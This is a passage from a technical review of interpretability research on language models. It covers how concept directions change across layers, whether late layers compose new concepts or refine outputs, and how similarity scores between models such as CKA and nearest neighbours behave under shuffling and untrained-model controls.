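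Henry describes the direction as settling at the end of a region. Where that direction could be compared with the one a layer later, the average cosine was 0.83, versus about 0.71 for one step inside a region. The direction still changes, but more slowly, and Henry did not measure whether it lasts until the output.

The ablation results don't show that settling matters either. In 69% of the combinations, removing the settled direction just after each region reduced the final separation more than removing the peak direction at each peak. Compared with removal at other layers of similar depth, it had a larger effect in 53% of the combinations, no better than chance. Ablation therefore seems to work better in later layers, whether or not the direction has settled there.

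Other researchers need to replicate the series. Henry withdrew several claims in the revised papers. Language models wrote the test sentences, and human raters judged only about 63% of the examples for causation and deception to be valid, because the contrasting texts often expressed the opposite of the concept rather than leaving it out.

Henry also cites Sofroniew and colleagues, who found in 2026 that the geometry of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was stable across depth, particularly from the early-middle to the late layers. This finding is compatible with rotation, because rotating all 171 directions together would leave every angle between them unchanged. For example, joy could stay close to excitement and far from grief while the directions of all three changed.

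### Neurons moved to other layers

The main evidence for fixed directions comes from a November 2026 study by two researchers at Anthropic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examine the individual neurons of a transformer's MLPs. Each neuron adds a fixed vector v to the residual stream, multiplied by an activation a that depends on the context. Leaving out any constant offset, the MLP's output is

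m(l) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_n v_n.

Research on neurons has often focused on the texts that activate them, but Shone and Dunlap also look at what the neurons add. For example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct makes the same contribution, promoting "John", for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two contexts have little in common, and an automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

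Shone and Dunlap interpreted the vectors with the Jacobian lens, which translates each vector into the tokens it tends to promote. They then moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If each layer had its own coordinates, a vector that promotes "John" at layer 28 should promote something else, or nothing recognisable, at a distant layer.

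This is better evidence than a high cosine because it tests how the rest of the network responds to a vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also report that steering with these vectors works about as well as steering with trained methods.

However, the residual stream makes some stability almost inevitable. A vector added at layer 10 reaches the output step in the same form as one added at layer 20, unless later layers cancel it. A vector that promotes "John" directly through the unembedding matrix will therefore tend to do so from either layer. The result is more informative for neurons that act through later layers, because those layers could process the vector differently depending on where it enters.

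The finding also doesn't establish that concepts keep their directions. It covers only MLP neurons, while much of the information about context arrives through attention. The Jacobian lens can capture only meanings that tokens express. Even if every neuron's vector has a fixed meaning, a concept may activate different neurons at different depths.

### Fixed vectors and a drifting average

Henry's measurements and those of Shone and Dunlap can therefore both be right about the same network. Let d(l) be the difference between the average activations of texts with and without a concept. Since each layer adds to the residual stream,

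d(l+1) = d(l) + Δ(l),

where Δ(l) is the difference between the layer's average additions for the two kinds of text. Unless Δ(l) lies along d(l), the direction of d changes.

A hypothetical model might have three fixed directions related to sarcasm. The first represents exaggerated phrases such as "oh, great", the second a mismatch between the words and the situation, and the third the kind of reply likely to follow.

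| After | Added to d | d | Cosine with the early direction | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0° |
| Middle layers | (0, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | 0.45 | 63° |
| Late layers | (0, 0, 3) | (1, 2, 3) | 0.27 | 74° |

The final cosine is close to Henry's average of 0.285, although none of the three directions has changed its meaning. An early probe with w = (1, 0, 0) still works as well as before, provided that the noise along that direction hasn't grown. The angle alone therefore doesn't determine how much of the separation an old probe can still use. A rotation of 60 degrees halved it in the example at the start of this section, while the larger angle here leaves it intact.

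The projection of d(l) onto the original direction can distinguish real rotation from the addition of related information, if we don't first scale d(l) to length 1. In the sarcasm example, the projection stays at 1. In the rotation example, it falls from 4 to 2 because the later layers remove part of the old difference and write it in a new direction. Henry scales each direction to length 1, so the published cosines mix the two effects.

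The single-token features fit this account. The input already specifies which word it is, so later layers have little to add, while a concept such as sarcasm depends on context that the network incorporates over many layers. The direction for a word should therefore change less from layer to layer than the average direction for sarcasm.

Accumulation probably doesn't explain everything. If it did, and the noise stayed the same, early probes for preferences should have worked in the late layers, but they transferred poorly. Later layers must have removed the early signal or added unrelated variation along its direction. Even if no layer removes a signal, it can become harder for later layers to use, because their input is a rescaled copy of the residual stream. In the sarcasm example, when d is scaled to length 1, the early component has length 1 at first but only 0.27 at the end.

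## Do the later layers form new concepts?

As the residual stream grows, it dilutes early concepts and also limits how far a late layer can change its direction. Adding a vector of length 1 at a right angle to another of length 1 turns it by 45 degrees, but adding it to one of length 10 turns it by less than 6 degrees. The second half of a language model may only refine an output that the first half has largely settled. The opposing claim is that later layers still compose concepts, combining earlier results into something no earlier layer held. Csordás and colleagues make the most detailed case that later layers only refine.

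### Smaller additions after the midpoint

In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, Csordás and colleagues divided the length of each layer's addition by the length of the vector entering the layer, ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the layers, fell sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and grew again only in the last few layers. Some decline is expected because the vector gets longer as layers add to it, and training usually penalises the large weights a late layer would need to keep the ratio steady. These effects explain a gradual decline better than a sharp one.

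They also measured the cosine similarity between what each layer adds and the residual stream. A value near zero suggests that the layer writes something new, a negative value suggests that it erases what is already there, and a positive value suggests that it strengthens it. The values were positive for a short stretch near the start, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. The sign changed around the middle, and later layers mostly strengthened what was already in the stream.

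The paper acknowledges that the cosine can miss new features when a layer also strengthens old ones. Suppose the stream is (10, 0) and a layer adds (1, 1). The cosine is 0.71, which looks like strengthening, although half of the addition's squared length lies in a new direction. Superposition makes the cosine even harder to interpret. The main results also come from only 10 problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. Other Llama models showed a similar drop, but the later layers of the Qwen 3 models contributed more, and Qwen 3 32B seemed to use all its layers.

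### Skipping a layer

A more direct test is to skip a layer, passing its input unchanged to the next one, and measure how much this changes what later layers add. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest change over all positions and prompts, so that even a layer needed only occasionally would show an effect. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed later additions much less than skipping one in the first half, but it affected the prediction about as much. The later layers therefore seem to adjust the output without building much on one another. Logit-lens readings also began to approach the final output quickly from about the middle of the network, which fits Gupta and colleagues' guess-then-refine pattern.

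In a second version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only up to a certain position in the text and measured the effects on later tokens. Apart from a few at the very top, layers in the second half had almost no effect on the computations at those tokens. They conclude that these layers don't compute intermediate results for later tokens to reuse.

Part of this result follows from the architecture. Layer 70's output at one position can reach later positions only through attention in layers 71 to 80, while layer 10's output has 70 layers in which to do so. A late layer could also form a concept that is useful only for predicting the next token. For example, once a model has predicted "49" as the next token, later positions can read the 49 from the text. The test on future tokens is therefore good evidence about what late layers pass on, but weak evidence about what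 they form. The late layers' small influence on one another at the current token is stronger evidence about what they form, although skipping one layer may also have little effect if several layers share the same step.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

If later layers compose, problems with more steps should make more use of them. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score,

d = (1·e₁ + 2·e₂ + … + L·e_L) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_L),

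where e_l is the effect of skipping layer l on future tokens. They used 20 problems for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 questions for each chain length in MQuAKE, whose questions link two to four facts. The score did not rise with difficulty or chain length.

They also tested how long the model needed a token by replacing its activation with an uninformative average, one layer at a time. On an arithmetic problem, the model needed all the tokens, including those for later steps, until about the middle of the network. If it had carried out the steps in order, it should have needed the later numbers for longer.

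*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended these tests to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They compared HellaSwag (everyday language understanding), GSM8K and the 2024 AIME mathematics contest. The table gives the relative depth at which refinement starts in the 64-layer Qwen 2.5 32B.

| Sign that refinement has started | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME |
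|---|---|---|---|
| Additions begin to strengthen the stream | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Logit-lens divergence from the output falls below half its maximum | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Logit lens and output share more than 30% of their top five tokens | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The share of layers that refine the model's output varies little with the task but a lot with the measure. It is almost a third on the first measure and about a twentieth on the last. The measures can also be unstable. In one 1.5B model, the second measure gave 0.75 on HellaSwag, 0.07 on GSM8K and 0.89 on AIME. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning did not use more of their depth, so Hu and colleagues attribute these models' better reasoning to longer text.

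One problem with using MATH or AIME to test depth is that a model that writes out a solution can spread a hard problem over hundreds of tokens, each of which needs only a small step. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, avoided this by using family stories with a one-word answer. In one, Stella is Kenneth's wife, Gregory is Stella's son, Jim is Gregory's son, Adrian is Jim's brother and Juan is Adrian's brother, so the model should complete "Juan is Kenneth's" with "grandson". Each story linked 2 to 10 relationships, which the model had to combine before producing any tokens.

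In smaller models, the logit lens began to show correct answers at the same layer for short and long chains. In four of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, correct answers appeared several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Composition predicts this difference, but the models were also less accurate on long chains, and a lower accuracy curve can look as if it starts rising later.

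Curth and colleagues changed one relationship in a story, then restored the original activation at one layer and position at a time. In longer stories, information generally moved from the changed word to other positions at an earlier layer. After training on the task, both GPT-2 and Pythia models started combining information at earlier layers and finished at later ones when the chain of relationships was longer.

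A depth score is an average, so it could miss such a change. If an easy problem relies equally on layers 30 to 50 and a hard one on layers 20 to 60, both score 40, although the hard one uses nearly twice as many layers. Csordás and colleagues' flat scores therefore show that the average depth of the computation doesn't change, but the range of layers it uses could still widen.

Transformers can learn to use more depth for later steps. All the small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic did so, especially when they had to predict only the answer. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model had little such effect. In Curth and colleagues' study, the models that adapted their depth most had lost their general language ability and did poorly on chains longer than those in training. Ordinary pretraining may therefore leave fewer layers free for long chains.

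### What the extra layers of a deeper model add

Csordás and colleagues also asked whether a deeper model computes anything that a shallower one does not. They trained a linear map from each of the 28 layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each of the 48 layers of Qwen 2.5 14B, 1,344 maps in all, and measured each map's relative error,

‖h₁₄ − f(h₁.₅)‖ / ‖h₁₄‖,

where f(h₁.₅) is the map's prediction of the larger model's activation h₁₄. If the larger model used its extra layers for new computation, the smaller one should predict only about 28 of its layers well. Instead, the best matches lay along a diagonal, with layer 14 of the small model corresponding to roughly layer 24 of the large one. They conclude that the larger model spreads the same computation over more, smaller steps.

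The diagonal is good evidence that the two models work in a similar order, but weaker evidence that the larger one forms no new concepts, because these could lie in the part of the activations that the maps fail to predict. A concept that accounts for little of an activation's variance would hardly change the error, and the J-lens results suggest that such concepts can matter a great deal. Also, because training the maps took 80 GPU-days, the comparison covers only one pair of models, which differ in width as well as depth.

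Across 132 open base models, Csordás and colleagues found that greater depth strongly predicted higher benchmark scores, even after they controlled for the width of the residual stream and the MLPs. This doesn't settle whether the later layers form new concepts, since extra layers could help by making the final probabilities more accurate. The regression also didn't control for the amount of training data, which may differ between shallow and deep models.

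Removing layers gives more specific evidence. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that shallow layers matter most for retrieval and for assigning probabilities to given text, while middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning and for generating text. This favours composition in the later layers. But small errors can accumulate when a model writes a long answer, so removing later layers might ruin the answer even if they only refine what earlier layers computed.

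### Texas on the way to Austin

The clearest case of composition within a single forward pass comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to trace which active features strengthen which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin".

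Lindsey and colleagues then tested this path in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and made the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". The output therefore depended on the intermediate answer, although they also found a shortcut alongside the two steps. They report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts and that they chose their examples from the successes. The experiment shows that a model can compose, but if the chain finished in the first half of the layers, the later layers could still be only refining existing concepts.

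In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), when models answered two-step questions correctly, the final answer was readable at the last token in 71 to 86% of cases. The answer was present by the middle-to-upper layers, and the upper layers then promoted it as the output. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained models on questions with up to four steps, such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of the instructor of [person]?" Interventions showed that shallower layers handled the earlier steps and deeper layers the later ones. This is strong evidence that these models combine the steps in order across layers, but they were trained specifically for the task.

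In ordinary models, some of the best evidence for late composition comes from the Jacobian lens (J-lens). When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated the sum, the intermediate results 21 and 42 became the top readings only after about 70% of the depth. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer of the method, gives an example from the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. For the prompt "the animal that spins webs has", "spiders" was the top J-lens reading at layers 22 to 24, words for body parts such as "legs" appeared at layer 25, and the logit lens showed "eight" at layer 29.

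These examples are single prompts, and a concept can form before a lens can detect it. But interventions show that such concepts affect the model's output. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, replacing "spider" with "ant" along the lens directions changed the answer from 8 to 6. Suppressing the active J-lens directions reduced performance on a controlled multi-step task almost to zero, though the model could still continue ordinary text fluently.

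### When the answer appears first

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the assumption that models take the steps of a question in order. The researchers selected MQuAKE questions that the model answered correctly, both as a whole and step by step. They copied activations from these questions into a placeholder in another prompt and checked which names the model then produced.

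For two-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the intermediate answer became readable before the final answer, as expected. The intermediate answer was first readable at layer 4.6 on average, at the position of the question's subject, and the final answer at layer 10.1, at the last token. For four-step questions, the final answer was readable at the last token by layer 4.2, before the first intermediate answer was readable at the subject's position (layer 5.6). At the last token, the results of the four steps appeared in reverse order, with the fourth at layer 4.2, the third at 6.1, the second at 13.2 and the first at 19.4.

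An early reading could be a guess from the wording of the question, since a question about a currency, for example, has few likely answers. Liu and colleagues describe the early recall as similar to intuition, and their interventions suggest that its influence depends on the model. In GPT-J, an older and weaker model, disturbing early activations at the last few tokens did more damage than disturbing those at the subject, but in Llama it did much less.

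The result also affects how to interpret Csordás and colleagues' flat depth scores, since they come from the same dataset. If a model can partly guess the answer to a four-step question, the number of steps in the question doesn't measure how many steps the model takes. Many of the questions were also too hard. Llama 3 8B correctly answered both the full question and all its separate steps for only 275 of the 840 four-step questions that Liu and colleagues classified.

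### Where composition is strongest

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to locate composition in Qwen3 8B, using 10 GSM8K questions. For each pair of attention heads, they recorded the length of both heads' outputs at every generated token. Their composition score measures information that only the two heads together carry from one token to the next, and their preservation score measures information that each head carries separately. Heads with relatively high composition scores were concentrated in the middle layers, while heads that mainly preserved information were more common near the input and output. When they combined attention and MLPs, composition was strongest in the middle to late-middle layers.

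The length of a head's output doesn't identify the concepts it carries, so a high score may only mean that two heads vary together in a complicated way. In a second experiment that tests abstraction more directly, Zhang and colleagues wrote sequences that followed the same pattern in different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a probe on one vocabulary to recognise the pattern in what a layer adds to the running total, then tested it on the other vocabulary. The probes transferred best in the middle layers, where the words themselves were harder to identify. Because the probes read only each layer's addition, they show where the network adds the pattern, not just where it is still present.

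In Gemma 3 12B, removing the heads with high composition scores reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did. Removing the heads that mainly preserved information reduced it the least.

The results are closer to those from Llama than the two papers' conclusions suggest. In both, layers in the first half or the middle write new directions or erase old ones, and later layers mostly strengthen what is already in the stream. The results differ mainly in how far composition continues past the midpoint.

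### What the results predict for a three-step question

Suppose the question about Dallas had one more step and asked for the river that runs through the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model would have to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin, and then to the Colorado River. The results lead to different predictions for this question.

| Result | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Layer skipping in Llama 3.1 70B | The model has found the river by about the midpoint. Skipping a later layer changes the probability of "Colorado" but hardly affects what the layers above it add. |
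| Flat depth scores | The extra step does not shift the computation to later layers. |
| Linear maps between Qwen models | A deeper model takes the steps at the same relative depths as a shallower one, with more layers for each. |
| Scores of 132 models | Deeper models answer more such questions correctly, but the scores don't predict how. |
| Family stories | In larger models, "Colorado" becomes readable several layers later than the answer to a one-step or two-step question would. |
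| Texas replaced by California | An early replacement changes the answer to a river in Sacramento. The same replacement has little effect once the model has found Austin. |
| Early recall in MQuAKE | "Colorado" may be readable at the last token before "Texas" or "Austin". |
| Composition scores | Removing heads in the middle and late-middle layers does the most damage. The scores don't predict the order of the steps. |

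Several of these predictions are compatible. A model could find Texas and Austin in the first half of its layers and make "Colorado" more likely in the second half, which would fit both the replacement experiment and the layer skipping. Late layers could also work out the river for the current token without affecting any future one. And if the model wrote "Texas" and "Austin" before answering, each token would need only one step, so even a model that composes would not need more depth.

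Two disagreements remain when the tokens and tasks are the same. One is whether models build one result on another within a single pass. They do at least sometimes, because replacing an intermediate result, such as Texas or the spider, changes the answer as recombination predicts. Csordás and colleagues are therefore wrong to write, as a general statement, that models don't break problems into subproblems and recombine the solutions. Their results may still describe what models usually do on written maths problems.

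It is unclear whether the second half of the network keeps composing new concepts from earlier ones. The readings for 21, 42 and "spiders" suggest that it does, but the layer-skipping results in Llama suggest that late layers hardly depend on one another. Nobody has reported both measurements on the same prompts and model. For the river question, one could find the layers where "Austin" first becomes readable at the last token and skip them all at once. If those layers are past the midpoint and skipping them stops later layers from adding "Colorado", then the second half is composing concepts.

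## How much of the likeness between models survives controls?

The claim that different networks have similar middle layers is based on similarity scores, which mean little unless we know what two unrelated networks would score. That baseline depends on the measure, the number of inputs and the size of the networks. Size matters especially because the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that networks become more alike as they get larger and better, and some scores rise with size even when two networks have nothing in common.

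### What unrelated activations score

Let X and Y be two tables of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each has n rows, one per input, and d columns, one for each number in the activation. Linear CKA divides ‖YᵀX‖² by ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖. Each of the d² entries of YᵀX is a sum of n random products, and its square averages n, so ‖YᵀX‖² is about nd². The off-diagonal entries of XᵀX also contribute about nd² to ‖XᵀX‖². But each of the d entries on the diagonal is a sum of n squares, or about n, and together they contribute another n²d. The expected score is therefore about

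nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d).

With d = 4,096, the width of Llama 3 8B, two unrelated layers score about 0.80 on 1,000 inputs and about 0.04 on 100,000.

Width also inflates the scores of layers that are related. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as layers get wider, however little they share. In the paper's idealised case, two layers of width d whose CKA would be c with unlimited inputs score about (cn + d) / (n + d) on n inputs. With 1,000 inputs and a width of 4,096, a true value of 0.25 appears as 0.85, only slightly above the 0.80 that unrelated layers would score.

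Mutual nearest neighbours has a much lower chance level. If two layers are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one layer has a k/(n − 1) probability of being among its k nearest neighbours in the other. For k = 10 and n = 1,000, the expected overlap is about 0.01, regardless of the layers' width.

Real activations also have a lower CKA baseline than random numbers, because they vary mostly along a few directions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average score when one pairs the inputs of two layers at random:

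√(P_X P_Y) / (n − 1), where P = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The λs are the variances along a layer's principal directions, and P, the participation ratio, is roughly the number of directions that carry substantial variance. If 50 directions share the variance equally, P is 50 and the chance level on 1,000 inputs is 0.05, even in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. Language models fall between the extremes. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared models on randomly paired sentences in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* and found that CKA for whole sentences averaged 0.15 to 0.18.

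### Searching for the best layers

Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so Huh and colleagues compared every pair of layers and kept the highest score. This favours deeper models because they have more pairs to compare. Two 10-layer models have 100 pairs of layers, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. If the chance scores varied independently around the same average with a normal distribution, the highest of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,024 about 3.2.

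When Gröger and colleagues simulated models with random activations, the best CKA score rose steadily as they added layers. In real models, neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the effect is smaller than it would be if layers were independent. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so the effects of depth and width usually occur together.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a procedure that works for any similarity measure:

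1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the highest score, s.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each image goes with a random caption. Use the same shuffle for all of the model's layers, recompute every score and again keep the highest.
3. Repeat step 2 several hundred times with new shuffles. Sort the resulting scores together with s, and let the threshold t be the value at the 95% mark.
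4. Report (s − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if s is below t.

In the example above, s is 0.85 and t is about 0.80, so the calibrated score is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, which is the true value. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum still gives deeper models higher scores by chance.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated Huh and colleagues' image-caption comparison, using 12 language models and 17 vision models. Some layers had eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models. The Procrustes score, which they computed for only four of the vision models, measures how closely one set of activations fits the other after the best rotation.

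| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration weakened the evidence that global similarity grows with capability, but all 204 pairs of models remained more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. A version of CKA that responds only to small distances showed no similarity after calibration, so the models seem to place the same inputs near each other, but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues call their revised claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle's work on relations between things. The hypothesis is that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods but not on a shared global geometry.

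### Shared relations or shared distances

CKA covers all pairs of inputs and depends on the distances between them, while mutual nearest neighbours covers only close pairs and ignores the distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a contrast between the two measures' results cannot show which of these differences is responsible. The paper therefore introduces a measure that covers the whole set of inputs but ignores distances.

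The measure builds a minimum spanning tree for each layer by going through all pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and linking two inputs unless a chain of earlier links already joins them. With n inputs, this gives n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two layers have in common. In the earlier example with six animals and vehicles on a line, networks A and B have the same tree because each item links to the next along the line in both. Their score is 1, compared with 0.83 for mutual nearest neighbours. The link from horse to bicycle counts fully, although its length is 5 in A and 1 in B.

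After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models shared more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more. You et al. conclude that networks converge on relational structure globally as well as locally.

They then brought distances back in. After scaling each network's distances to a common unit, they multiplied each shared link by

(shorter length / longer length)^(1/τ),

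where a smaller τ is stricter. At τ = 1, a link that is twice as long in one network counts half. At τ = 0.1, a difference of 7% is enough to halve it. The tree score then fell to 35% of its original value, and the same weighting reduced the nearest-neighbour score to 39%. Some fall was inevitable, because no weight exceeds 1. It is more informative that the growth with model size also flattened as τ decreased, at both scales. On this evidence, the networks share relations more than distances.

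The evidence that models share global relations is weaker than the tree score suggests. Shi and colleagues prove that the tree always links every input to its nearest neighbour. In network A, four of the five links join nearest neighbours, and only the link from horse to bicycle connects the two groups. In the vision and language models, about 88% of the shared links joined nearest neighbours, so the tree score mostly repeats a local measurement. The models also shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size.

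How local a comparison is also depends on the number of inputs. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 inputs, but the closest 0.001% of a million. Shi and colleagues discuss another 2026 study, *Back into Plato's Cave*, in which the overlap between vision and language models collapsed on larger sets of inputs unless k, the number of neighbours compared, grew in proportion. The models agree reasonably well on which 1% of inputs are most similar to a given one, but much less on the closest matches.

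### When calibration removes too much

Shi and colleagues also argue that the calibration procedure can hide real global convergence. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, and the highest score after shuffling comes from the layers with the highest chance level. These may not be the layers that are most alike when the inputs match. The numbers below are invented.

| | Small model | Large model |
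|---|---|---|
| Highest real score | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Chance level at that pair of layers | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Highest chance level at any pair of layers | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Score calibrated with the highest chance level | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Score calibrated with the pair's own chance level | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The large model is more similar at its best layers, but the procedure ranks it lower because the activations in some other layer vary in many directions. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the trend of CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from each model's activations separately, which suggests that the drop is weak evidence of what the models have in common. When they fixed the layers in advance, at half depth or at the end, calibration did not reverse the trend.

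This is a good reason to treat global convergence as an open question, but it doesn't explain everything. Unbiased CKA has a chance level of zero at every layer, and by Shi and colleagues' formula its chance scores on 1,024 inputs have a standard deviation of only about 0.001. Calibration should therefore hardly affect it, yet in Gröger and colleagues' results its trend fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. Neither paper's account of the calibration readily explains such a large fall.

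### Untrained networks as a control

Shuffling tests whether two networks represent matching inputs more similarly than randomly paired ones, but it doesn't show that training caused the similarity. Two untrained networks might both place sentences that share many words close together.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this in a study of 16 language models from eight families. They used 800 problems, 200 each on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations, and recorded the activation at the last token of each. Most of their comparisons cover the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, which form 91 pairs. Untrained versions of these models were more alike than the trained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, made the same comparison for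 one pair, Qwen2 0.5B and FLAN-T5, using a few dozen words and phrases.

| Study | Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang | CKA | 0.612 | 0.864 |
| Usama and Chang | Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.435 | 0.592 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

The CKA results are poor evidence that training makes models less alike. On 800 inputs, unrelated random 4,096-dimensional activations would score 0.84, close to the untrained models' 0.864. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the trained pair's low CKA to a few activation dimensions with very large values. Such dimensions also lower the participation ratio, which lowers the chance level. The difference in raw CKA between trained and untrained models may therefore largely reflect a difference in chance level.

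The neighbour scores avoid this problem, but they give opposite results, possibly because of where the activations are taken. Attention in an untrained transformer is nearly uniform, so the vector at the last token of a problem resembles an average over its words. Problems that share vocabulary or come from the same test would then be neighbours in different untrained models. Single words and short phrases have much less of this overlap.

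Other evidence suggests that training makes models more alike. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that trained encoders were 30 to 100 times more similar than their untrained counterparts on two measures. Zhou and colleagues compared models each trained on a single language and found that CKA on translated sentences rose with the amount of training text. The models trained on 100 and 1,000 megabytes have the same architecture, so extra width cannot explain the rise between those two amounts. The effect of training seems to depend on the inputs and on how one summarises them, so researchers need an untrained control in each study before they attribute similarity to learning.

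### Similar readings of a problem, different answers

Usama and Chang also asked whether models that represent a problem similarly then reason about it similarly. They split each model at a decision layer, the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before this layer and 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. They conclude that language models encode a problem in similar ways but solve it in different ways.

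The late score is low enough that the chance level in those layers must be far below the 0.84 for random activations. But the size of the drop is uncertain. In another analysis of the same models, Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.944 for middle layers and 0.917 for deep ones, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. The result may depend heavily on how they group the layers. Even a low CKA after the decision layer would not prove that the models reason differently, since a few large output-related dimensions could reduce it on their own.

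Their most surprising result was that models were more alike on hard problems than on easy ones. CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. They suggest that attention spreads more evenly over a hard problem, which leaves less room for models to differ. In mathematics, however, models were more alike on easy problems (0.89) than on hard ones (0.76).

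With so few problems, the chance level could be very high. For random activations with 4,096 numbers, the formula gives 0.95 for both groups, which is higher than either measured score. Real activations have a lower chance level, but how much lower depends on their participation ratio. If that ratio were 100, the chance level would be 0.50 for the hard problems and 0.45 for the easy ones. Without shuffled scores for each group, we can't tell how much of 0.897 or 0.830 reflects anything the models share.

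The finding that hard problems score higher is more reliable than the scores themselves. Hard problems also scored higher on mutual nearest neighbours (0.645 compared with 0.584), whose chance level here is below 0.05. In four models without instruction training, the hard group was larger, which should have lowered its chance level, but it still scored higher (0.962 compared with 0.827). However, the four kinds of problem have different formats, and CKA depends mostly on large distances, so a different mixture of formats in the hard group could by itself change that group's score.

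In a final experiment, Usama and Chang tested whether models share information about their own correctness. A probe trained to predict whether one model would answer correctly was right 66% of the time on another model, only about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). They then removed the directions that best predicted correctness, which changed 1.5% of answers on problems that every model had solved and 5.5% on problems that at least ten models had solved.

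The paper describes the shared information as epiphenomenal, meaning that the models contain it but hardly use it. The evidence for this is thin. The first group had only five problems, so with 14 models, 1.5% would be about one answer in 70. The information was removed at only one layer, and the removal method, like amnesic probing, can miss information that the model uses. More importantly, a direction that predicts correctness may only reflect how hard a problem looks. Removing it might not change the answer, even if the model relies on many other things that it shares with other models.

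### What is left of a shared middle

Even after controls, there is good evidence that separately trained networks have something in common. The best comes from Zhou and colleagues, whose models shared no training text, vocabulary or weights. Across 36 pairs of languages, CKA in the last layer averaged 0.70 for translated sentences and 0.15 for shuffled ones. Using the shuffled average as the threshold gives a calibrated score of about 0.65. For individual words and their translations, the scores were 0.36 and 0.03, or about 0.34 after the same correction.

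They also showed that one model can use another's activations. Using translated sentences, they fitted a single rotation from the English model's activations to the German model's. They then inserted a rotated English activation into the German model while it was completing a sentence about a country's capital. In most cases, the German model switched to the capital that was the English model's answer to its own prompt. The method also worked for other languages. Since a rotation preserves all distances, this is stronger evidence of a common geometry than successful stitching.

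Calling representations "mostly shared" across models still overstates the likeness. The best match Huh and colleagues found between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16. Models that take the same kind of input are much more alike, but no single percentage describes how much they share, because the result depends on the measure and the size of the neighbourhoods.

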